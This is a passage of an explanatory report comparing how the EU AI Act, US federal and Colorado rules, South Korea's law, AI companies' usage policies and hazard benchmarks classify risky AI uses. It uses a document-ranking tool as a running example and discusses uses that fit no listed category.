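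| 8. Justice and democracy | Helping judges interpret facts and law; influencing votes | Campaign logistics |

The areas in Annex III are defined by different principles. Biometrics is a technique, employment is a part of life, and law enforcement is a kind of user. Polygraphs appear in both the sixth and seventh areas. These overlaps do little harm because the entries carry nearly the same duties, though among these uses only biometric systems can currently need an assessment by an outside body.

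The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, so falling under one of its area headings is not enough to make a use high-risk. The Commission can change the list only by formal legal acts under conditions in Article 7. If a company invents a harmful workplace use of AI that nobody foresaw in 2024, it has no high-risk duties for that use until the Commission adds it to the list, although a ban or other laws may still apply. The fixed list also lets a company find out whether its uses are high-risk by reading 25 entries, at least in principle.

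The draft also says that the credit entry covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings and not companies. The entry therefore excludes tools that score companies from their balance sheets. It also excludes checks on an owner who personally backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons in their business activities, but gives an example in which a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business isn't evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. Whether the entry covers a system that scores a self-employed plumber could therefore depend on which data the lender uses.

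Human involvement doesn't affect whether a use is on the list. Officials reason that a person checking the output doesn't change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is high-risk, so it would be odd if a provider could avoid the high-risk tier by promising it. However, human involvement can matter under the Article 6(3) exemption mentioned earlier. The Commission was supposed to publish final guidelines by 2 February 2026 but was still consulting on this draft in May.

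### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 of the Act covers uses where the main worry is that people will be misled. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition. These duties add to the Act's others, though the usual four-layer pyramid diagram of the Act obscures this. Both sets of duties therefore apply to the chatbot mentioned earlier that interviews job applicants.

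All other uses make up the bottom of the pyramid. The Commission labels this tier "minimal or no risk", and a diagram in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, labels it "not regulated". Neither label is quite right, because data protection and consumer law still apply, as does the Act's own Article 4, which requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Legislators weakened that article in July, and it no longer requires a sufficient level of literacy. Military, defence and national security uses are outside the Act altogether, as are systems built solely for scientific research. A military targeting system is therefore absent from the high-risk list because of the limits of EU powers, not because of any judgement about how dangerous it is.

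### What applies in the EU now

In December 2026, the bans and the transparency duties apply and the high-risk duties do not. The dates, after the July amendment, are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the Act, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of output by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
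| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products |

The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that legislators gave extra time for marking but not for the other transparency duties. They postponed the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

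If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design, and the provider can keep selling the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Under these provisions, if the company sold the document-ranking tool from the earlier example in 2026 and never changed its design, the hiring department could use it indefinitely without the high-risk duties applying. A public benefits office would have until August 2030 to comply. Because most software changes often, when the duties take effect will depend largely on which updates regulators consider significant.

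### A general test for US agencies

OMB took the opposite approach to a closed list. Its memorandum M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), starts from the definition of high-impact AI given earlier. The output has to be a principal basis for a decision or action, and the effect has to fall on at least one of six things:

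1. privacy, civil rights or civil liberties
2. access to programs such as education, jobs, housing, credit and insurance
3. access to vital government services and resources
4. people's health and physical safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets, such as valuable property and sensitive or classified information

The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Five concern physical danger: safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services, moving robots and vehicles, weapons and active defence, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. The other ten are healthcare, access to government facilities, sanctions and trade controls, limits on protected speech, law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, biometric identification in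 public places, government services and benefits, federal employment, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision.

An agency can rebut the presumption that a listed use is high-impact. An official who concludes that the use doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its reasons. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time. Unlisted uses are also high-impact if they meet the definition. In the EU, by contrast, a regulator can't classify a use as high-risk under Annex III if it isn't listed there, though a provider can argue that a listed use isn't high-risk.

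The presumption is limited because it applies only where the AI already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, which is half of the definition of high-impact. An agency therefore presumes that a decision about benefits is significant, which few people would dispute, but still has to judge how much the AI contributed, which is harder. The memorandum doesn't define "principal basis". It explains elsewhere that risks can arise when AI merely informs a decision or silently fails to act, but an agency could recognise such a risk and still conclude that the use isn't high-impact.

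M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024. M-24-10 labeled AI "rights-impacting" if it was a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to critical government services. The other label, "safety-impacting", applied to AI that produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

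Each label had its own list of uses presumed to fall under it, and rights-impacting AI carried extra duties, such as letting people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. About 13% of the federal uses reported for 2024 fell under one or both labels, according to *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), which Martorana wrote as federal chief information officer.

Merging the labels made the scheme simpler, and it still covers most of the same uses. The definition no longer includes the environment, and the minimum practices no longer include opting out, though they still include appeal. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact no longer has an entry for education, which had included detecting cheating and influencing admissions. Education remains in the definition, so an agency using AI for admissions has to determine for itself that the use is high-impact. The single label also gives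 the public less information, since it could refer to a faulty brake controller or an unfair loan decision.

The memorandum has been in force since April 2025, and agencies had a year to document that they were following the minimum practices. It does not cover private companies, state governments, national security systems or AI embedded in common commercial products such as word processors.

### Tests in Colorado and South Korea

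Colorado's AI statute, Senate Bill 24-205, covers private companies, which OMB's memorandum does not. Under the version passed in 2024, a system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". A decision is consequential if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight fields: education, employment, lending and financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services.

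The fields serve the same purpose as the EU's areas, but the statute has no closed list of uses within them. A new kind of hiring software would be covered as soon as someone used it to make hiring decisions. The drawback is that it is unclear what counts as a "substantial factor". The 2024 text defined this as something that assists in making the decision and is capable of altering its outcome, which seems easier to meet than OMB's "principal basis". For example, a score that is one of six things a loan officer considers could alter the outcome without being the main reason for it.

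In 2025, Colorado legislators delayed the statute's start to 30 June 2026. Proposals to rewrite it have circulated since the governor signed it, so anyone who may have duties under it should check the current text.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act classifies a system as "high-impact AI" if it may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and also operates in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, loan screening, transport, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add fields by decree.

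Because both parts of the test must hold, a harmless tool in a hospital isn't high-impact, and neither is a dangerous tool in an unlisted field. Korean companies must check in advance whether their AI qualifies, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer, which is useful because the test requires so much judgement.

### What AI companies forbid

Companies that supply AI models have usage policies, which customers accept as part of the contract. The policies apply wherever the customer is, and a company can enforce them by closing an account. Companies often revise their policies, so the date of each version matters.

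OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban some uses and set conditions on others. Customers may not use its models for purposes such as developing weapons or sexualising children. They may automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas only with human review. These areas include employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, medical and legal matters, essential government services, migration, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list closely resembles Annex III, even including "product safety components".

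Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 similarly bars customers from making automated decisions without human supervision in high-risk domains if those decisions have a material detrimental effect on individual rights. Its examples of high-risk domains are employment, healthcare, finance, legal matters, housing, insurance and social welfare.

Anthropic's September 2025 policy lists "high-risk use cases" in law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the output before it is released, and the customer must disclose that AI was involved. The requirements apply only to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The employment category includes résumé screening, but employers mostly do this internally, so it is unclear how often the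 requirements would apply to it.

Human review plays a different role in these policies than in the law. OpenAI and Google use it to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. The EU and OMB treat it as one duty among several, and a use with human review remains high-risk or high-impact. A company can't easily inspect its customers' testing or appeals procedures, so a simple condition makes sense. The condition is also easy to meet superficially. A recruiter who glances at a ranked list and clicks "approve" has arguably reviewed it.

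### Lists of hazardous content

Another kind of list classifies a model's outputs. AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, measures how often a chatbot responds unsafely to thousands of test prompts. It has twelve hazard categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health, law and finance.

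A tester can apply these categories by reading the prompt and the response, without knowing who the customer is or how the response will be used. This makes the benchmark practical for comparing chatbots but almost useless for deciding whether a hiring tool needs an appeals process. A ranking of 200 job applicants by suitability contains nothing hateful, violent or private, and any harm would come from how a recruiter uses it.

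Laws that sort AI by use have the opposite problem, since they can miss dangerous outputs. Annex III has no entry for explaining how to make a nerve agent, because no provider would state that as a chatbot's intended purpose. The EU addresses such dangers mostly through separate rules for general-purpose models. It doesn't fully separate uses from outputs, though, because its new ban on intimate material made without consent depends on what the output shows, including whether a body is realistic or cartoonish. AIR 2024, the scheme that merged government and company policies, allows categories based on either uses or outputs, but a reader still has to know which kind each entry is.

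### One tool under nine schemes

The three customers of the document-ranking tool show how much the drafting matters. In the table, each office belongs to an organisation that the scheme covers. For OMB's memoranda, for example, the hiring department might be part of a Veterans Affairs hospital.

| Scheme | Marketing team | Hiring department | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No specific duties | High-risk | High-risk if the tool is meant to help assess eligibility |
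| M-25-21 | Not high-impact | Presumed high-impact if the ranking is a principal basis | Presumed high-impact if the ranking or summary is a principal basis |
| M-24-10 (replaced) | No label | Rights-impacting, on the same condition | Rights-impacting, on the same condition |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Not high-risk | High-risk if a substantial factor | High-risk if a substantial factor |
| South Korea | Not high-impact | High-impact if it may significantly affect rights | High-impact if it may significantly affect rights |
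| OpenAI, October 2025 | Allowed | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human review |
| Google, December 2024 | Allowed | Allowed with human supervision | Allowed with human supervision |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed | Safeguards if the output reaches consumers | No category of its own; finance may cover it |
| AILuminate | No difference | No difference | No difference |

None of the schemes calls the marketing team's use risky. The EU's AI Act does regulate emotion recognition, but it defines this as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software that labels reviews as angry or pleased isn't covered. If the team ran the same analysis on recordings of complaint calls, it would probably be using a high-risk system.

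The hiring department gets the clearest answer in the EU because Annex III mentions its exact task, to "analyse and filter job applications". Under OMB's test, the answer depends on how recruiters use the ranking. If they read only the top thirty applications and choose among them, the ranking is an aid in judging those thirty but the only basis for rejecting everyone else. A sensible agency would call the use high-impact, though the memorandum leaves it room to consider only the people it interviewed.

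Colorado's 2024 test avoids most of this dispute because a ranking that decides which applications get read can plainly alter the outcome. Under OpenAI's policy, the dispute returns as a question about human review. Recruiters have reviewed the decisions to interview some applicants, but it is hard to say that anyone has reviewed the decisions to ignore the rest.

The benefits office is hard to place under the EU Act. The relevant entry covers systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility" of people for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Sorting a queue arguably does none of these. The summary is harder to exclude, because caseworkers read it before they read the evidence. The Commission's draft guidelines exempt preparatory functions only if they don't feed outputs that materially influence how an individual case is examined, and a summary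 that drops a line from a doctor's letter could easily have that influence. OMB's category is broader, covering the ability to apply for benefits, decisions on them, and fraud detection.

The same software doing the same work can fall under different rules depending on the employer. A private hospital in Ohio that uses software to rank job applicants falls outside M-25-21, and outside the EU Act unless someone uses the output in the EU. A federal hospital using the same tool has to test it and offer rejected applicants an appeal where appropriate, provided its officials accept that the ranking was a principal basis for the decision. If the software runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI's requirement for human review applies to both hospitals.

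## What happens to uses that fit no category?

Suppose a fourth customer, a letting agency, buys the document-ranking tool to rank people applying for flats. Colorado's legislators included housing among their eight fields, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all name it in their usage policies. But Annex III has no entry for choosing tenants. Respondents to a public consultation raised the omission, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first official review of the EU's lists. Unless a regulator interprets the credit-scoring entry broadly enough to cover it, the agency's use falls into the AI Act's lowest tier, along with the marketing team's use of the tool on customer reviews.

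### Why every scheme has leftovers

Bowker and Star argue that every classification has a residual category, whether or not its designers named it. Designers run out of time or money before they have covered every case, and new cases keep appearing after they finish. They also build each scheme to answer particular questions, and Star (2010) points out in *Residual Categories* that a thing is residual only relative to some set of questions. Tenant screening, for example, fits no category in the EU's scheme but is covered by one in Colorado's.

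Some classification schemes have categories for whatever fits nowhere else. Statisticians in Australia and New Zealand reserve codes ending in 99 for occupations "not elsewhere classified", and their scheme had 77 such categories when Star wrote. They put an occupation there if too few people worked in it to matter numerically. Star objects that this rule would put the prime minister in a leftover category. A similar rule for diseases would do the same with a rare case of bubonic plague.

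Some uses that fit no category don't have an "other" box either. In *Enacting silence*, Star and Bowker (2007) define residual categories as those that a given system cannot formally represent, which covers more than the "other" line on a form. The difference matters for AI law because someone can at least count the uses recorded under "other".

Cases go unclassified for largely unrelated reasons. A person may refuse to answer a survey or misunderstand the question, a clerk may be unable to make sense of the reply, or nobody may have a name for the thing yet. In the early years of AIDS, health officials associated the disease with gay men, so they had no category for patients who had caught it from a blood transfusion or while caring for the sick. Those patients stayed unclassified for several years.

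The hardest cases to find are in the wrong category and look normal. Star met a homeless man in San Diego who had a prescription for HIV drugs and sold them to buy food. He appeared in the statistics as a patient receiving treatment.

Cases that fit no category drop out of view because "other" lets the people sorting them set them aside and get on with their main task. The reason a case was put there is usually lost, so an analyst looking at the total can't tell refusals to answer from illegible handwriting or something new. Star recommends starting from the experience of the people who end up in the category, which is good advice for an ethnographer but hard for a statistics office with millions of records to follow.

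Researchers who estimate the burden of disease have at least measured one such blind spot. They call a recorded cause of death a "garbage code" if it can't be, or shouldn't be, the underlying cause. Heart failure is an example, since something else made the heart fail. Naghavi and colleagues (2010), in *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data*, examined records of 743 million deaths from 145 countries. Under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, 24% of deaths had a garbage code, down from more than 43% under the seventh. The share was about 11% in Australasia in 2005 and over half in Thailand. Reassigning these deaths to more likely causes changed how causes ranked within countries.

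Many garbage codes look like ordinary diagnoses, so counting the boxes marked "other" would have missed them. The researchers could find them because doctors had at least filled in a certificate for each death.

### A tier with no definition

The AI Act has articles on banned practices, on high-risk systems and on transparency. No article defines the lowest tier, which the Commission calls "minimal to no risk". A use gets there by not appearing anywhere else, and it can fail to appear for several reasons:

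| How the use reached the lowest tier | Example | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators excluded it by name | Detecting financial fraud | The text of Annex III |
| The Commission reviewed it and thought it less risky than the listed uses | Cameras that detect traffic offences | The Commission's report |
| The provider claimed the Article 6(3) exemption | A listed use that the provider considers harmless | An entry in the EU database |
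| It belongs to a listed area but matches no listed use | Some software for chasing debts | None required |
| Nobody thought of it | Unknown | None |

Only the top three rows reflect a judgement about the use itself. The label "minimal risk" fits them reasonably well, though a fraud detector can harm someone whose account it freezes. For the bottom two rows the label is a guess. "Unassessed" would be more accurate, but it would be misleading for spam filters and video games, which people can judge to be fairly safe without studying them.

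A provider whose system fits no listed category doesn't have to register it or record why it isn't high-risk. As a result, nobody has a list of the systems in the lowest tier that regulators could search for dangerous uses. The Act encourages providers in this tier to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

### Harmful uses that nobody listed

Apps that undress people in photographs are the clearest case so far. The Commission concluded that they fell outside the two original bans that seemed as if they might apply, on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, because the apps do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. A victim may never use the app. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had stated this conclusion in a letter to a lawmaker. The two new bans took effect 22 months after the original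 ones. In the meantime, criminal law could apply to some of the people using such apps, but the AI Act did not forbid selling them.

Politicians closed this gap fairly quickly because the harm was easy to see and describe, and they were already negotiating an amendment that could cover it. Chatbots that offer companionship or emotional support are a harder case. One member state asked whether support chatbots should count as high-risk, and many respondents to the consultation raised the same worry. The European Commission replied that most such chatbots match no use in Annex III. A chatbot that infers emotions from a user's voice or face would be high-risk, and one marketed as treating a specific mental health condition would probably be a medical device. A chatbot that holds the same conversations by text and advertises "wellbeing" would be neither. It would be subject only to the transparency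 duties and, in the worst cases, the ban on manipulation.

AI used in permit decisions shows how a use can have a recognised risk and still carry no duties. Another member state wanted Annex III to include AI that helps authorities decide who gets a driving licence, a firearms licence or a permit to handle explosives. In May 2026, the Commission found little evidence for this and put the idea on a list for monitoring. In July, legislators wrote in the preamble to the European Union's amendment that bias in tools for assessing permit applications can restrict people's rights or shut certain groups out of public services. They gave this as a reason to let organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when checking systems outside the high-risk tier for bias. They also stated that these checks are optional.

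### The case for a closed list

A closed list has advantages, and the legislators chose it knowing that it would miss some uses. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the high-risk category "limited and proportionate". Firms can quickly check their uses against the list. A general test like OMB's requires someone to assess each use, which for a small company with a dozen harmless tools is a lot of work that benefits no one.

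Other laws still apply to uses in the lowest tier. When the Commission sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents for its review, it found that almost half were outside the Act's scope or covered by other EU laws. Many concerned privacy or copyright, where a duty under the AI Act would have added little except paperwork.

Both arguments are weaker for borderline uses. The letting agency gets little certainty, because a tool that weighs applicants' debts may or may not count as credit scoring. Data protection law gives rejected tenants some rights over their information, but unlike the high-risk rules, it doesn't require the software company to test the ranking for accuracy before selling it.

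Mistakes under the two kinds of scheme also harm different people. When a closed list misses a harmful use, the people whom the system judges are harmed, and most of them will never know. When a general test is vague, companies spend money on legal advice, face delays, and complain to legislators. Legislators therefore probably get a distorted picture of which mistakes are more common. A closed list would still be a reasonable trade-off if officials added missing uses promptly.

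### How the EU can empty its lowest tier

Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, a page with the text of that provision, officials must assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of bans need changing. Any change then follows one of these routes:

- **Adding or modifying a use.** Under Article 7(1) the Commission can do this itself by a delegated act, a legal instrument that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. They have three months, which either can extend by another three. The use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.
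- **Removing a use.** Article 7(3) also allows this by delegated act. The Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.
- **Adding an area or a ban.** This takes ordinary legislation. The Commission need not report on new areas until August 2028, and after that only every four years.

Officials judge whether a new use is risky enough by considering its intended purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, the kind of data it processes, and the harm it has done or could do. Novelty or public concern alone is not enough.

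The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas. Tenant screening could go under essential services, and debt collection under essential services or justice. A companion chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of the eight. If it fits none, the Commission could not add it without a new law, however strong the evidence of harm.

The Commission has completed one review so far, and it has added nothing to Annex III and removed nothing from it. The review was due in August 2025 and came out on 20 May 2026. Legislators could have changed the annex directly in July, but they left its wording alone. The next review is due in 2026.

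The Commission waited mainly because it thought it was too early to act. Most of the member states that responded agreed, since the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them. This reasoning is sensible, but legislators have since postponed those rules to December 2027, which will also delay that experience.

The evidence in the review also has the problems Star describes. The consultation drew 547 responses, and around 20% of respondents suggested new uses, broader entries or new areas for Annex III. The Commission reported that a substantial number thought the existing list adequate, but it included everyone who left the question blank in that group. A blank answer might come from someone who was content with the list or from a privacy lawyer who ran out of time. Counting them all as satisfied gives the existing list more support than respondents expressed.

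The incident data are also limited. The 3,791 incidents came from a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and covered January 2024 to May 2025. Officials examined about 30% of them more closely, and about a third of those, or roughly a tenth of the total, seemed to belong to one of Annex III's areas. A "considerable number" of these matched an area but no listed use. The Commission gave no figure because the database has only short summaries and many incidents were impossible to classify with confidence. The largest group it singled out was political disinformation, mostly deepfakes.

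Most entries in that database start as news stories, so it over-represents harms that are easy to notice, as the incident-based taxonomies do. Providers of high-risk systems will eventually have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but providers of unlisted systems won't, so regulators will keep learning least about the uses they most need to discover. The Commission gave the lack of recorded incidents as one reason for leaving independent study tools off the list. That lack is weak evidence of safety when thousands of pupils use a tool at home and nobody collects complaints.

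### Schemes that label their leftovers

Some designers include a category for cases that fit no other. NVIDIA's Aegis datasets, which developers use to train software that filters harmful conversations with chatbots, have one. Annotators sort exchanges by content, so the taxonomy classifies outputs rather than uses. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes 13 main risk categories and nine rarer ones. An annotator who sees a harm that matches none of the named categories can choose "Other". One who can't tell whether an exchange is harmful, perhaps because the context is missing, can choose "Needs Caution".

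Separate labels for "harmful, but of an unlisted kind" and "not sure" preserve information that a single label would lose. They also let users of the data decide how to treat uncertain cases. NVIDIA trained two versions of its filter on the same labels, a "defensive" one that treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a "permissive" one that treats it as safe. EU legislators made a single choice for everyone, which was to treat unlisted uses permissively.

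The Dutch government's public register of algorithms describes how public bodies use software. Its classes are high-risk AI systems, other algorithms with a substantial impact on people, and "other algorithms". The third is a residual category, but each entry in it has a description and names the organisation responsible, so anyone who suspects that a municipality has filed something serious there can look it up and ask. However, organisations choose the class themselves, and readers can't look up unregistered algorithms.

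The amended AI Act does have one explicit catch-all category, though it is unrelated to the risk tiers. A new annex assigns codes to types of AI so that authorities can specify which systems each outside assessor is competent to check. Code AIH 0401 covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Agentic systems, or agents, carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. They are among the most widely discussed products in the industry in 2026, so the code will probably soon apply to many systems. An assessor approved for AIH 0401 may know a great deal about agents but nothing about the other technologies the code covers. The Commission can fix this fairly easily by adding codes through delegated acts.

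### Reading a growing "other" share

One way to test a scheme that has an "other" category is to check whether the share of uses in that category is growing. For example, if a government's inventory lists 80 of 1,000 uses under "other" one year and 300 of 2,000 the next, the share has risen from 8% to 15%.

The figures alone don't show why more uses are being classed as "other". Departments may have started using AI in ways the designers didn't foresee, which would be a good reason to revise the categories. But new staff may be writing vague descriptions, or officials may have noticed that "other" carries fewer duties. The designers may have deleted a category, so that the uses it covered now count as "other". Some schemes, such as the MIT causal taxonomy, also put cases that fit two categories under "other", so a rise there may come from overlapping categories rather than new kinds of use.

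Someone has to read the 300 entries. If 120 of them describe the same use, such as agents that book officials' travel, the scheme probably needs a category for it. If a second coder following the same instructions moves half of the entries into existing categories, the problem is how they were coded. If the entries are all different and few of them matter, the residual category is working as intended.

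A small or stable "other" share doesn't by itself show that the categories fit. Coders under pressure to avoid "other" will push a new use into the nearest category, where it becomes hard to find. Adding a vague category like "general business operations" would also shrink the share, because it would absorb nearly everything in "other", but readers would learn less about the uses.

Frequency is also a poor guide to which uncategorised uses deserve attention first. The Australian and New Zealand rule gives an occupation its own category when enough people do it. That suits labour statistics, but the AI Act defines risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability. If a single hospital used AI to decide who gets a donated liver, that would be one entry in 2,000, and a rule based on numbers would leave it under "other".

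## How can one AI system fall on both sides of a boundary?

Uses that appear on a list can also be hard to classify. Under the EU AI Act, a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo stored in their passport is not high-risk. The gate becomes high-risk if it also compares the face with a criminal database, even though the camera, the traveller and most of the software may be the same.

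The example comes from the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, which give cases on both sides of many such boundaries. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. They were still a draft in July, according to the think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the final version may differ. Companies have good reason to read them anyway, since breaking the Act could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

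### What the provider wrote

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its own documents. Under the European Commission's draft, a system is covered even if a listed use is only one of its intended purposes. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so it can be high-risk even if no customer ever uses it in the listed way.

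Suppose the firm that makes the document-ranking tool sells the same product to everybody, and its brochure mentions both job applications and customer reviews. A marketing team may do nothing risky with the tool, but the draft, read literally, still classifies the team's version as a high-risk system because the firm also intended the product for hiring. The firm could avoid this by selling a separate marketing edition with its own instructions and a brochure that doesn't mention hiring.

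Under the European Commission's general principles, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently limit it or rule out the listed high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and easy to foresee. The provider's presentation of the system includes contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertising as well as the manual. Banning a use in the terms is not enough if the rest of the material promotes it, as when a firm's terms forbid hiring decisions but its website carries a testimonial from a satisfied recruiter.

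This principle could catch some of the most popular AI products, since the OpenAI and Google policies described earlier allow automated high-stakes decisions with human review rather than ruling them out. In discussing the Article 6(3) exemption, the Commission writes that a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. If the same reasoning applies here, the review condition would not be enough of a limit, and a general chatbot sold under such a policy is a high-risk system, even when someone only uses it to write emails. Its maker would have to either forbid the listed uses wherever it describes the product, and lose the customers who want them, or meet the high-risk requirements.

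A lawyer for such a company could instead argue that, under the Act, a general-purpose tool has no particular purpose until a user gives it one. Article 25 supports this reading. It places the provider's duties on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk. It would be odd for legislators to include this rule if they thought most general-purpose systems were high-risk from the start.

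The lawyer could add that the Act separates intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, while the Commission treats a foreseeable use as a sign that the provider intended it. This second argument is weaker because misuse means using a system against its instructions, and sorting job applicants isn't misuse if the instructions allow every use.

The two readings lead to different results for, say, a café owner who pastes twelve CVs into a general assistant and asks which three people to interview. If the user fixes the purpose, the owner becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to test and document it, which is unreasonable. If the Commission is right, those duties fall on the company that built the assistant, which has engineers to do the work. That seems the better result, but it depends on the company's documentation. If that clearly and consistently excludes hiring, the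 assistant is no longer high-risk, and an owner who ignores the exclusion may become the provider after all.

Different authorities may also apply the principle, so they could disagree about whether very similar sales pitches are too broad. The European Union's July amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including a small firm's tool built on another developer's model.

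### Four ways out of the high-risk tier

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still keep it out of the high-risk tier through Article 6(3), known as the filter. It has to show that the system does one of four limited jobs. The European Commission gives cases that would probably qualify and cases that would not:

| Job | Would probably qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
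| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Spotting inconsistencies in a teacher's marking | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending an outcome for that claim |

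The jobs differ mainly in when the software does them. Preparation comes before the assessment starts, whereas a procedural task can also happen during it. Improving finished work and detecting patterns both come afterwards, but the draft allows more for pattern detection. Software that improves finished work may tidy or verify it but may not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position. Software that detects patterns may lead a person to overturn the original decision, if that person properly reviews the case, including what went into the first assessment. The software therefore has to give information about the discrepancy as well as flag it.

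All four jobs are based on the idea that the system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. According to one of the Act's recitals, this means the system does not affect the substance of the decision, and therefore its outcome, whether a person or a machine decides.

According to the Commission, a provider doesn't need to assess separately whether its system is risky. The provider may use the filter if the system does one of the four jobs, even though some risks remain. Otherwise, it can't get an exemption by showing that the system is harmless. These four conditions are the only ones unless the Commission adds more by delegated act.

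An AI system's influence on a decision and the harm it can cause usually go together, but not always. Software that assigns café staff to the till or the kitchen based on how well they did at each last month makes the whole decision, so it stays in the high-risk tier even if nobody minds either job. The Commission thinks software that flags incomplete forms, so that officials can return them to applicants, could pass as a narrow procedural task. But if a benefits office used it and it wrongly flagged a complete claim, the claimant might wait weeks for the money.

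The Commission's approach is still defensible because a provider can tell from its own design whether software ranks people or only files their letters. Estimating the harm the software might do across many offices is much harder, and a firm that grades its own product has an incentive to be lenient. US agencies have more discretion under M-25-21, because an official can argue that a listed use has no significant effects.

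In the same paragraph, however, officials add that the four conditions should be read narrowly, because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. They also want providers to read the conditions in light of the "materially influence" test. A firm whose software fits the words "preparatory task" must therefore still ask how far the output sways the decision, but it need not ask how badly somebody might be hurt.

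### The bar on profiling

None of the four exemptions helps if a system profiles people. Any system that falls under Annex III and performs profiling is always high-risk.

The definition of profiling comes from EU data protection law. It covers automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. AI systems are always automated, so any dispute will be about whether the system uses personal data and whether its aim is to evaluate a person in this way.

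Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement. A benefits office could send claims from pensioners to its pensions team without profiling them, but it would be profiling if it used age and address to predict which claimants will miss an appointment. Customs software that judges the risk of a shipment from its container number, contents, route and payment method is also outside the definition of profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

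The bar also applies when a system profiles people other than those the listed use is about. In one of the European Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find recruitment decisions that depart from its usual pattern. That use alone might qualify for the filter, but the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. This is profiling, so the system is high-risk even though the people profiled are the recruiters, not the applicants.

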